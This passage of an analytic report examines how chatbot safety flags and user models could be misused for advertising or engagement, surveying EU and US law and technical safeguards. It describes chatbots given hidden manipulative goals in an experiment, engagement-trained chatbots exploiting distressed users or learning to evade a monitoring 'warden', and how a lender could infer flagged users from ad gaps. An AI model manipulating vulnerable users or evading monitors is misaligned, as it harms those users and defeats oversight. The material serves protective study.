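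The exception most useful to the company is explicit consent. The company would have to ask her separately about each new purpose, and she could withdraw her consent at any time. But she might agree just to dismiss the request. In RTM's case, the UK Court of Appeal, applying almost the same definition of consent, held that a customer's vulnerability does not invalidate consent properly obtained through a click.

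A data protection authority doesn't have to prove that the ads worked or hurt her. If it establishes that the company used the flag, the company has to show that the use was lawful and risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. However, it is difficult to find out whether the company used the flag. Users can request their data, but a list of flags doesn't show which systems read them.

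The European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A narrower definition could make it easier for a company to replace the woman's name with a code, pass the flag to an advertising partner, and argue that the partner held no personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

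### A ban that consent can't lift

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, has a stricter rule for advertising. An online platform can't show someone ads based on profiling that uses health or other sensitive data, even if the person agrees. An authority would have to prove that the flag influenced which ads she saw, but not that the ads harmed her.

The main doubt is whether a chatbot counts as an online platform. The DSA defines online platforms as services that store what users provide and distribute it to the public, as Facebook does, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is normally private. The DSA would therefore stop Meta from using a flag raised by its assistant to choose ads on Instagram, but it might not stop a stand-alone chatbot from using such a flag to choose the ads below its answers.

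The rule also doesn't cover the product team's plan, which involves no advertising. The largest platforms have a broader duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission supervises these platforms itself and leaves most others to national authorities. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA through addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. But those features reach every TikTok user, and a breach involving one woman's flag would be much harder to detect.

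### When influence causes serious harm

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems influence people, wherever the data came from, so it could also apply to a latent user model. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under both bans, an authority must show that the system's objective or effect was to materially change the person's behaviour, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The authority doesn't have to prove that the company intended the harm.

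Using the flag to choose a mattress ad would probably not meet this standard. A chatbot that begged the woman to stay whenever she mentioned phoning her sister would come much closer, but the authority would still have to link those messages to a serious harm in someone who was already in danger.

The Commission's guidelines on these bans, published in February 2025, are not binding but show how the Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. However, they treat disability as a long-term impairment, so someone with chronic depression may qualify but someone in a sudden first crisis may not. They also exclude loneliness from the second ban because anyone can experience it, although a company that uses manipulative techniques to exploit loneliness could still breach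 the first.

Fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, the highest of any law discussed here. But its ban requires proof of significant harm, and most individual ads do little damage, so the ban is a poor way to keep safety data out of an advertising system. Roeingh (2026) also points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not design the Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

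### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law may fit the product team's plan better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bars traders from using undue influence to get consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A suicide flag is good evidence that the company knew of the misfortune. Such knowledge matters under the directive, although it made no difference to consent in RTM's case.

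On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two clarifications in the proposal. Continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a decision the law protects, so an authority wouldn't need to show that the woman bought anything. The proposal also recognises that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances as well as from categories such as age or disability.

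The proposal would also close the gap in the DSA by extending the limits on advertising based on sensitive data, and on profiling minors, from online platforms to all traders, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A stand-alone chatbot could then no longer use the flag to choose the woman's ads, even with her consent.

However, the Commission left out a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities in general, even though its own impact assessment had favoured one. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists emotional and financial distress among the vulnerabilities that had worried the Commission. The narrower ban would cover a flag for suicidal thoughts, because that is health data, but it probably wouldn't cover a flag for money trouble after a divorce.

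The proposal addresses prolonged use through new rules on addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and another on child safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that users would get the right to turn such features off. That would help the woman only if she recognised the chatbot's behaviour as a feature and felt able to switch it off.

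The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. None of this is law yet, because the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it. The rules would apply a year after they entered into force.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. If the woman lived there, the main federal rule would be the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. Deception is easier to prove if the company has made a promise. If it had said that it used safety flags only for safety, using them to choose ads would be deceptive. The FTC brought a similar case against Twitter over phone numbers collected for security.

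A company could avoid that charge by promising less. The FTC would then have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The second condition should be easy to prove when consumers don't know that a flag exists. The first is harder because a single ad rarely causes measurable injury.

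In 2023, the FTC used both approaches against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. It alleged that the company had promised to keep health information private but had shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. This is the closest American precedent for the advertising team's plan, although the team would use the flag internally rather than share it with other companies.

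States have their own consumer protection laws. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that its product has industry-leading protections for young people. If the states win, the same argument could also work against a company that prolonged a distressed user's conversations, though it would be less useful against the advertising plan.

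Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further than the federal rule. It covers inferred health data and requires a company to get consent before using that data for a purpose it has not disclosed. Individuals can also sue under the act.

### Chatbot laws that require detection

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, broadly those that can hold an ongoing, human-like relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and to refer them to help. Some of the laws also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

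The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires crisis referrals but doesn't limit what else a company does with the signal that triggered one. A company can't offer a companion chatbot without a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing suicidal content and refers users to a crisis service. From July 2027, the company must report each year how many referrals it made, without any information that identifies users. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law's only rule on long conversations is that the chatbot must remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

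The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars the supplier of a mental health chatbot from using what a person writes to decide whether to show them an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present it. California's law has no such rule. Utah only has to prove that the supplier used the person's words in this way, and can seek a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation.

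The one exception lets the supplier use a person's messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so the woman's distress could still lead to an offer of a paid upgrade. The law covers only chatbots that a supplier presents as able to help with mental health, or that a reasonable person would believe can help. It might therefore not cover a general assistant, even though people confide in it. The law also has no rule against keeping users talking.

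The scope of these laws will probably remain contested. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would stop chatbot providers from aiming ads at children and from selling or sharing their data, but it would not help the adult in this example.

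### Finding vulnerable people while collecting little

The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a rule called data minimisation. Some duties to detect danger don't conflict with this rule. California's law, for example, applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which a chatbot can often recognise from the current message and then forget. But Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and a chatbot can't recognise a repeated sign without some memory of the earlier one.

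Even the original flag needs a legal justification in Europe, because it is health data. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is hard to claim about someone typing coherent messages. A company may therefore have to ask for explicit consent to protect her, and those who refuse may be among those who most need protection.

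The DSA bans ads based on profiling if a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, but it doesn't require the platform to process extra personal data to find out. The proposed Digital Fairness Act has a similar provision. This spares adults from proving their age to see a webpage, but it also gives companies a reason not to estimate users' ages. A company that builds an age-prediction system to protect teenagers may acquire the knowledge that triggers the ban, while one that never estimates age can go on profiling teenagers for ads.

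The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, reverses this incentive. Galissaire explains that its protections would apply to every user unless the company had established that the person was an adult. Companies would then have a reason to check everyone's age, which means examining more data about adults too. Colorado's law already requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age.

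The KIDS Act also contains the provision closest to a rule for protective user models. By default, it would bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety required it. Roeingh points out that memory lets a chatbot take account of suicidal thoughts a child mentioned the evening before, but can also make the child more dependent on it. The proposal would let the company retain the warning sign, but not use other things the child had confided to make the chatbot seem like a closer friend.

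This seems a sensible compromise, and there is no obvious reason to limit it to children. Its weakness is the word "safety", since a company could call frequent check-in messages safety measures even if their main effect was to bring the child back. Companies would also have to avoid designs likely to create emotional dependency. That requirement might cover the worst cases, but Roeingh doubts that anyone can say exactly where attachment becomes dependency.

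### Should companies owe their users loyalty?

Most of these laws target a particular kind of data, product or harm. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating the relationship between companies and their users instead. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to act in their clients' interests. Clients have to reveal sensitive facts to get help, and they can rarely check how the professional uses those facts. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position and should be "information fiduciaries", with duties not to use people's data against them.

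The duties Balkin proposes for companies are narrower than a doctor's. A company could still show ads and make money from data, but it couldn't invite trust and then betray it. He also had a constitutional reason for proposing them. American courts may treat limits on how companies use information as limits on free speech, but they have long accepted that a lawyer can't reveal or exploit a client's secrets.

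Using the suicide flag to sell to the woman would clearly breach such a duty, even if the flag didn't count as health data and she couldn't prove that the company had lied to her. The duty would also cover the product team's plan, which most of the existing laws reach only in extreme cases or not at all.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen rejected the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their central objection is that the directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. A doctor may sometimes be tempted to put profit before a patient, but a company that depends on targeted advertising always has that conflict, because it earns more by collecting more data and holding people's attention longer. A serious duty of loyalty would therefore require the company to change its business, while a weak one would make it look trustworthy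 without changing it. Khan and Pozen thought lawmakers should consider restricting the business model directly or reducing the companies' market power.

Balkin replied that a law could require companies to put users' interests first, since directors' duty to shareholders has never entitled them to break the law. That answers the legal objection, but directors would still have a financial reason to interpret loyalty to users as loosely as the courts allowed.

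The objection is weaker for safety data than for advertising in general, because a company can stop using suicide flags to choose ads without giving up advertising. But a specific ban like Utah's can also stop that use, and it is easier to enforce. A duty of loyalty would add more in the product team's case, where no list of forbidden uses is likely to be complete. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot kept the woman talking for her sake or for the company's, which could be hard because a long conversation on a bad night might be what she needed.

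## Can engineering keep a protective user model from persuasive use?

Most of these laws help only if someone discovers what a company did with a flag. Engineers can try to make misuse difficult, but a safeguard against one kind of misuse may be useless against another. A curious employee might look up which users are in crisis. The company might change its policy after a takeover or a bad year and give the flags to its advertising team. Or a chatbot trained to keep people talking might learn to exploit distressed users without anyone intending it.

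### Watching the chatbot instead of the user

One approach is to look for manipulation in what the chatbot writes, which requires no user profile that a company could misuse. Wachowiak and colleagues tested this with their warden, the second model that privately advises the user. They recruited 120 people online, each of whom made four decisions with a chatbot's help: which of two candidates to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant, whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. The chatbot was honest in two of the conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling a fund with a high broker's fee.

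People made the choice the manipulative chatbot steered them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Some people would have made that choice anyway, so the warden may have removed more of the chatbot's influence than these figures suggest. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the rate fell by 19 percentage points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In the other tasks, the rate fell by 38 to 45 points.

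The warden also made people suspicious of honest chatbots. When the chatbot had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the coding task, the harm was smaller than it looks, because people who were reluctant to open a folder usually offered to upload particular files instead.

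Whether the warden is worth this cost depends on how common manipulation is. Let m be the share of conversations in which the chatbot is manipulative. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden prevents more mistakes than it causes when

35.0m > 8.6(1 − m)

This requires more than about 20% of conversations to be manipulative. Half the conversations in the experiment were, but in ordinary use the share is probably far lower. If it were 1%, a manipulated decision would have to be about 24 times as bad as a needlessly cautious one. That may be true when someone is investing their savings, but not when they are choosing a novel.

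In half of its conversations, the manipulative chatbot also received a profile of the user, with personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. The profile did not clearly help the chatbot. It raised the success rate by 20 points in the board task, lowered it by 19 in the hiring task, and made little difference in the other two. Each comparison used only about 30 conversations with a profile and 30 without, so chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The study was also far too small to detect a gain as small as the 0.43 points found in the largest persuasion trials.

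Wachowiak and colleagues then ran thousands of simulated conversations with language models in place of the human participants. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model small enough to run on a laptop, offered one of the best balances between stopping manipulation and not interfering with honest chatbots.

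That result makes it realistic to run a warden on the user's own device. The researchers suggest this as a way to protect privacy, since a warden has to read the whole conversation. A curious employee would then have no additional records to look at, and a company that changed its policy couldn't switch the warden off. A company that runs the warden itself can switch it off or instruct it to ignore sponsored products.

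A chatbot trained to keep users engaged may be harder to catch than the one in the experiment, which pursued a single hidden goal for about ten turns. A chatbot that encourages dependence over several months might never write a message that looks suspicious by itself. If a company trained its chatbot on conversations with a warden present, the chatbot might also learn to avoid triggering warnings. And a warden can't replace a user model in cases like the sleeping-drug question, where the danger comes from an honest answer.

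### Keeping the flags out of reach

If a safety layer does need flags, the company can store them in a separate database that only the safety software can open, and log each time an employee views one. It can also delete flags after a set period. If the layer flags 1,000 new people a day, deleting flags after 30 days leaves about 30,000 for an intruder or a new owner to find, compared with 365,000 if the company keeps them for a year. These measures help against a curious employee, but the company can change them. Deleting flags also gives little protection if the company keeps the conversations and can rebuild the flags from them.

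Another option is to process the data on the user's device, which could store the flag and send the chatbot only an instruction to be careful. But if the chatbot withholds the dose of zolpidem only from flagged users, anyone with a record of its refusals can identify those users. To keep the flag private, the company would have to send everyone the same answer and have the device remove the dose for flagged users before displaying the answer.

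OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a more elaborate design, Private Safety Processing, in August. It is for businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software and don't want OpenAI to keep their data. The conversations stay on the business's servers, or on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form with keys that the business controls. Software looks for signs of misuse across related conversations. When it finds any, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem. The business receives the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and has a legal duty to report.

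OpenAI built this, like its safety summaries, because some dangers are visible only across several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also thinks it needs to look across conversations. In June it began requiring business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. It later planned to let them store this data on their own servers or with a cloud provider, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

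That article also objects to both companies' plans because hiding data from employees doesn't hide it from the company's systems. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored, and the company wrote the software. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or a detailed explanation of its design. OpenAI has since released its system, and its developer documentation refers to a technical white paper about it.

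Some technologies could make such promises easier to check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues for confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Together they could let a customer verify that only an approved safety program can open the conversations, and that it returns only a category and a severity.

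Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. If the company can replace the program at any time, the next version could send back more information. Attestation would reveal that the program had changed, but someone outside the company would still have to inspect the new version and be able to reject it.

The terms can change too. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after notifying them in writing. Under one alternative, OpenAI keeps the customer's conversations in encrypted logs that its staff don't review unless the law requires it. Under another, which OpenAI can impose when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read conversations that its software has flagged. So the design protects well against a curious employee but less well against a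 change of policy, although a business that receives notice can take its data elsewhere.

None of this covers people with ordinary free or paid ChatGPT accounts, as Axios points out, and they are the most likely to confide in it. OpenAI has said it is developing features to keep their data private even from its own employees. But it plans exceptions for the most serious risks, including threats to someone's life, which it may pass to human reviewers. A woman who writes that she wants to die could fall under these exceptions.

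Private Safety Processing also suits hacking cases better than personal crises. When software flags a business for a possible cyberattack, the sensitive material is mostly in the conversations, and the label reveals much less. But a label like "self-harm, severe" is sensitive even without the conversation behind it. A lender could use that label to select distressed people, so hiding the conversations would mainly prevent it from tailoring its pitch to each person.

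No storage design restrains a chatbot trained on engagement. The chatbot has to read the conversation to reply, so it can form a latent user model without opening any database.

### Flags that can only switch persuasion off

Completely separating safety data from advertising would also rule out the kind of flag that could have stopped RTM's gambling offers. Advertising systems should be able to use such a flag to stop persuasion, but not to guide it.

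A company could do this with a gate between the advertising system and the user. The advertising system chooses an ad without access to the flag. The gate, which can read the flag, either lets the ad through or blocks it:

- no flag: show the ad that the system chose without the flag
- flag: show no ad

Under this rule, a flag can only remove ads that a person would otherwise have seen, so the company can't use it to select the person for an offer or to tailor the wording. The company can test the rule by switching on a flag in a dummy account and checking that no new or reworded ads appear.

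A similar rule could apply to the chatbot's answers, but it would need an exception. If a flag could only remove content, the chatbot could withhold the dose of zolpidem but couldn't add a crisis line's number. The company could allow a short list of additions, written in advance and identical for every flagged user. This would rule out the message about the dog, so some people might get less effective help.

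A weakness of the gate is that a list of people to leave alone is also a list of vulnerable people, as the Sky Vegas emails showed. Even a seller who never sees the list may be able to work out who is on it by noticing who doesn't receive ads.

The invented lender from earlier wants to reach a chatbot's 1,000,000 users, 57,500 of whom have a flag. The gate now blocks the lender's ads for everyone with a flag. Suppose the lender can see which individuals received its ad, and that 10% of unflagged users miss it in any given week because they don't open the app. After one week, 151,750 people haven't seen the ad, and 38% of them have a flag. After two weeks, if unflagged users miss the ad independently each week, 66,925 people haven't seen it, and 86% of them have a flag. The lender can then email those people.

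The company could hide the flagged users by also withholding the ad from a random fifth of everyone else for as long as the campaign runs. At least 246,000 people would then never see the ad, and only 23% of them would be flagged. But about 3.4% of them would be at risk, still above the 2% at which the lender's offer starts to make money. The lender would earn 182,400 by emailing all of them, about half of what the original list would earn it.

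Random noise is therefore a poor defence when sellers earn far more from one victim than they lose on a failed offer. It is safer to prevent sellers from learning which individuals received an ad, as OpenAI says it does by giving advertisers only totals. The company's own advertising system needs the same restriction. If it logs blocked ads, or learns from the gaps they leave in a user's record, it will end up with a copy of the flags.

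A gate offers only modest protection against an employee, who could submit a test ad for each user and note whose ads it blocks. Limiting the number of requests would help with that, but it would not stop the company, which could query the gate for all its users or reverse the rule. A chatbot trained for engagement could also get around the gate by recognising distress in the conversation. To prevent that, engineers have to change what its training rewards.

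### Removing the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by manipulating people. They start from "delicate state", a part of the world that a system could easily damage by trying to influence it, and for which designers can't easily write a good reward. Someone's preferences or political beliefs are an example. The proposal tries to remove any incentive to influence those beliefs, so designers don't have to decide which ones a system should encourage.

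Farquhar and colleagues analyse incentives with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. For a chatbot that receives a reward for keeping people talking, a simple version has two routes from the action to the reward:

reply → usefulness of the conversation → reward

reply → user's loneliness → reward

The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a route from its action to its reward. It therefore has an incentive to be useful, and another to make the user lonelier if lonely people talk for longer. *Path-specific* means that the training gives credit for only some of these routes. To cut the route through loneliness, the designers choose a harmless default reply and score every other reply as though the user's loneliness had developed the way it would have after the default:

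score(reply) = expected reward, given the reply and the loneliness that would have followed the default

Suppose, with invented figures, that a useful reply keeps a user talking for 5 minutes. A reply that makes her feel abandoned keeps her talking for 2 minutes directly and another 20 because she is lonelier. Ordinary training favours the second reply, by 22 minutes to 5. The path-specific objective excludes the 20 minutes caused by loneliness, so it favours the useful reply, by 5 to 2.

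*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, a system can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the outcome lies on a route from the system's decision to its reward. Cutting that route, as this method does, therefore removes intentional manipulation of the kind that concerned Susser and colleagues. On Klenk's account, though, the system could still manipulate people merely by disregarding whether its methods give them reasons.

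In a small demonstration, Farquhar and colleagues simulated an agent (a system that chooses actions) trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as though the person will stay on the path, so pushing has no value and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

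Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and for protection it often is. A chatbot can respond to a user's distress without having an incentive to cause it. But the same flexibility lets a system exploit weaknesses people already have. A lender's system trained this way would gain nothing by making people desperate, though it could still select people who were already desperate and profit from them, much as the agent benefits once the person is in the river.

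The method could limit tailoring if the designers also treated the user's beliefs and wants as "delicate", so that the system got no credit for results it achieved by changing them. An advertising system would then get none for a sale it made by changing what someone wanted, but a crisis chatbot would also get none for persuading someone to phone a friend. To separate these cases, the designers would have to decide which changes of mind the system may aim for, which is the kind of moral judgement the method was supposed to avoid.

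The evidence comes from a simulation of a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender received a point for each click, and users returned more often after good recommendations and became more interested in the topics they were shown. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but considered loyalty fair to influence, because a service can earn it by being good. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, and it added less than 15% to the training time.

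Preferences still drifted, however, even when the recommender chose articles at random. Removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't make it safe if it still changes them by accident. The method works best for things that are hard to damage accidentally. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove. Their example is political belief, which may be stable because people are influenced from many directions. The beliefs of someone alone with a chatbot late at night seem less stable.

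Leaving loyalty unprotected makes sense for a news site, but a company that wants to keep a distressed user talking is trying to influence that user's loyalty. For such a user, the designers would have to treat attachment to the chatbot as delicate too.

In practice, designers also need a correct causal diagram and a way to observe the delicate state, but psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe. When an action has effects over several steps, experiments can't generally measure how much of the effect came through each causal path, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Simulating how someone's loneliness would have developed after a default reply requires a user model. A simpler approximation holds the delicate state fixed at its starting value, but designers still have to measure that value.

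### Penalising changes in what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out that even a recommender with no incentive to manipulate its users can influence them in harmful ways. Designers may therefore want to measure how a system changes people directly. The researchers propose that a company predict how a new recommender will change people's preferences before releasing it, and then train the recommender to avoid large changes.

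Since nobody can list all the bad ways for preferences to change, Carroll and colleagues define a few that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, which they call natural, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random content. The training objective is

E[ r(current) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(natural) ]

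Here E is the average, and r is how engaging the user's chosen item is, judged by their current, initial or natural preferences. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third judgements count. Although the formula has only plus signs, it penalizes content that appeals only to preferences the recommender has created, because that content scores low on the other two terms. If someone came for cooking videos and now watches mostly angry political clips, another angry clip scores well on the first term and badly on the second.

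Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and therefore more profitable, if the recommender moved their preferences in certain directions. The table compares two recommenders trained for long-term results, one for engagement alone and one with all three terms weighted equally:

| Engagement judged by | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
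| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The first recommender held people's attention with content to which their earlier selves would, on average, have given a slightly negative value. The penalty corrected this but reduced ordinary engagement by about 30%, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily. The second recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so its improvement on that measure is less impressive than it looks.

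In those tests, Carroll and colleagues trained and judged the recommenders using the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can observe. They therefore also trained a model to predict preferences from 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen. A recommender trained with the penalty on these predicted users did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. But for a recommender trained on the predicted users without the penalty, the model overestimated the sum, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on these estimates would still have ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it would have underestimated the harm from manipulation.

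The predictive model is also an especially powerful user model. It predicts how a person's preferences will change under a recommender they have never used, which makes it much closer to an uplift model than to a risk flag. To train a manipulative recommender on the predicted users, a company only has to set the penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂ to zero. In the experiment, the recommender trained without penalties moved people away from what they had originally wanted, scoring −1.24 by their initial preferences.

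Choosing a baseline is also difficult. For someone in a depressive episode who watches bleak videos, initial preferences are a poor standard, because a recommender that helped them take an interest in other things would score worse. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system shouldn't try to freeze people's preferences, and they describe their safe changes as deliberately cautious. Using random content as the baseline avoids that problem, but random content is hardly natural, and random replies from a chatbot would be useless.

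*Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops the idea into a limit on influence. It compares a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline system:

divergence at time t = d(expected preferences under the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

The function d measures the distance between the two. Designers would limit how large this distance gets and how fast it grows, while leaving room for people to change in ordinary ways. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. Where preferences can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people do when they face the same choice.

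A company, or preferably an outside auditor, could measure a chatbot's influence on users' choices without creating psychological profiles that an employee could read. It could randomly give some users the baseline chatbot, later offer everyone the same decision, and compare the groups' averages. This would reveal a sudden change in the chatbot's influence, whether it came from a new policy or from training on engagement.

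Averages would miss the most targeted manipulation, though, because a large effect on a few people can produce the same average as a tiny effect on everyone. To find the people the chatbot had exploited, the auditor would have to know which users were vulnerable and compare them with the others.
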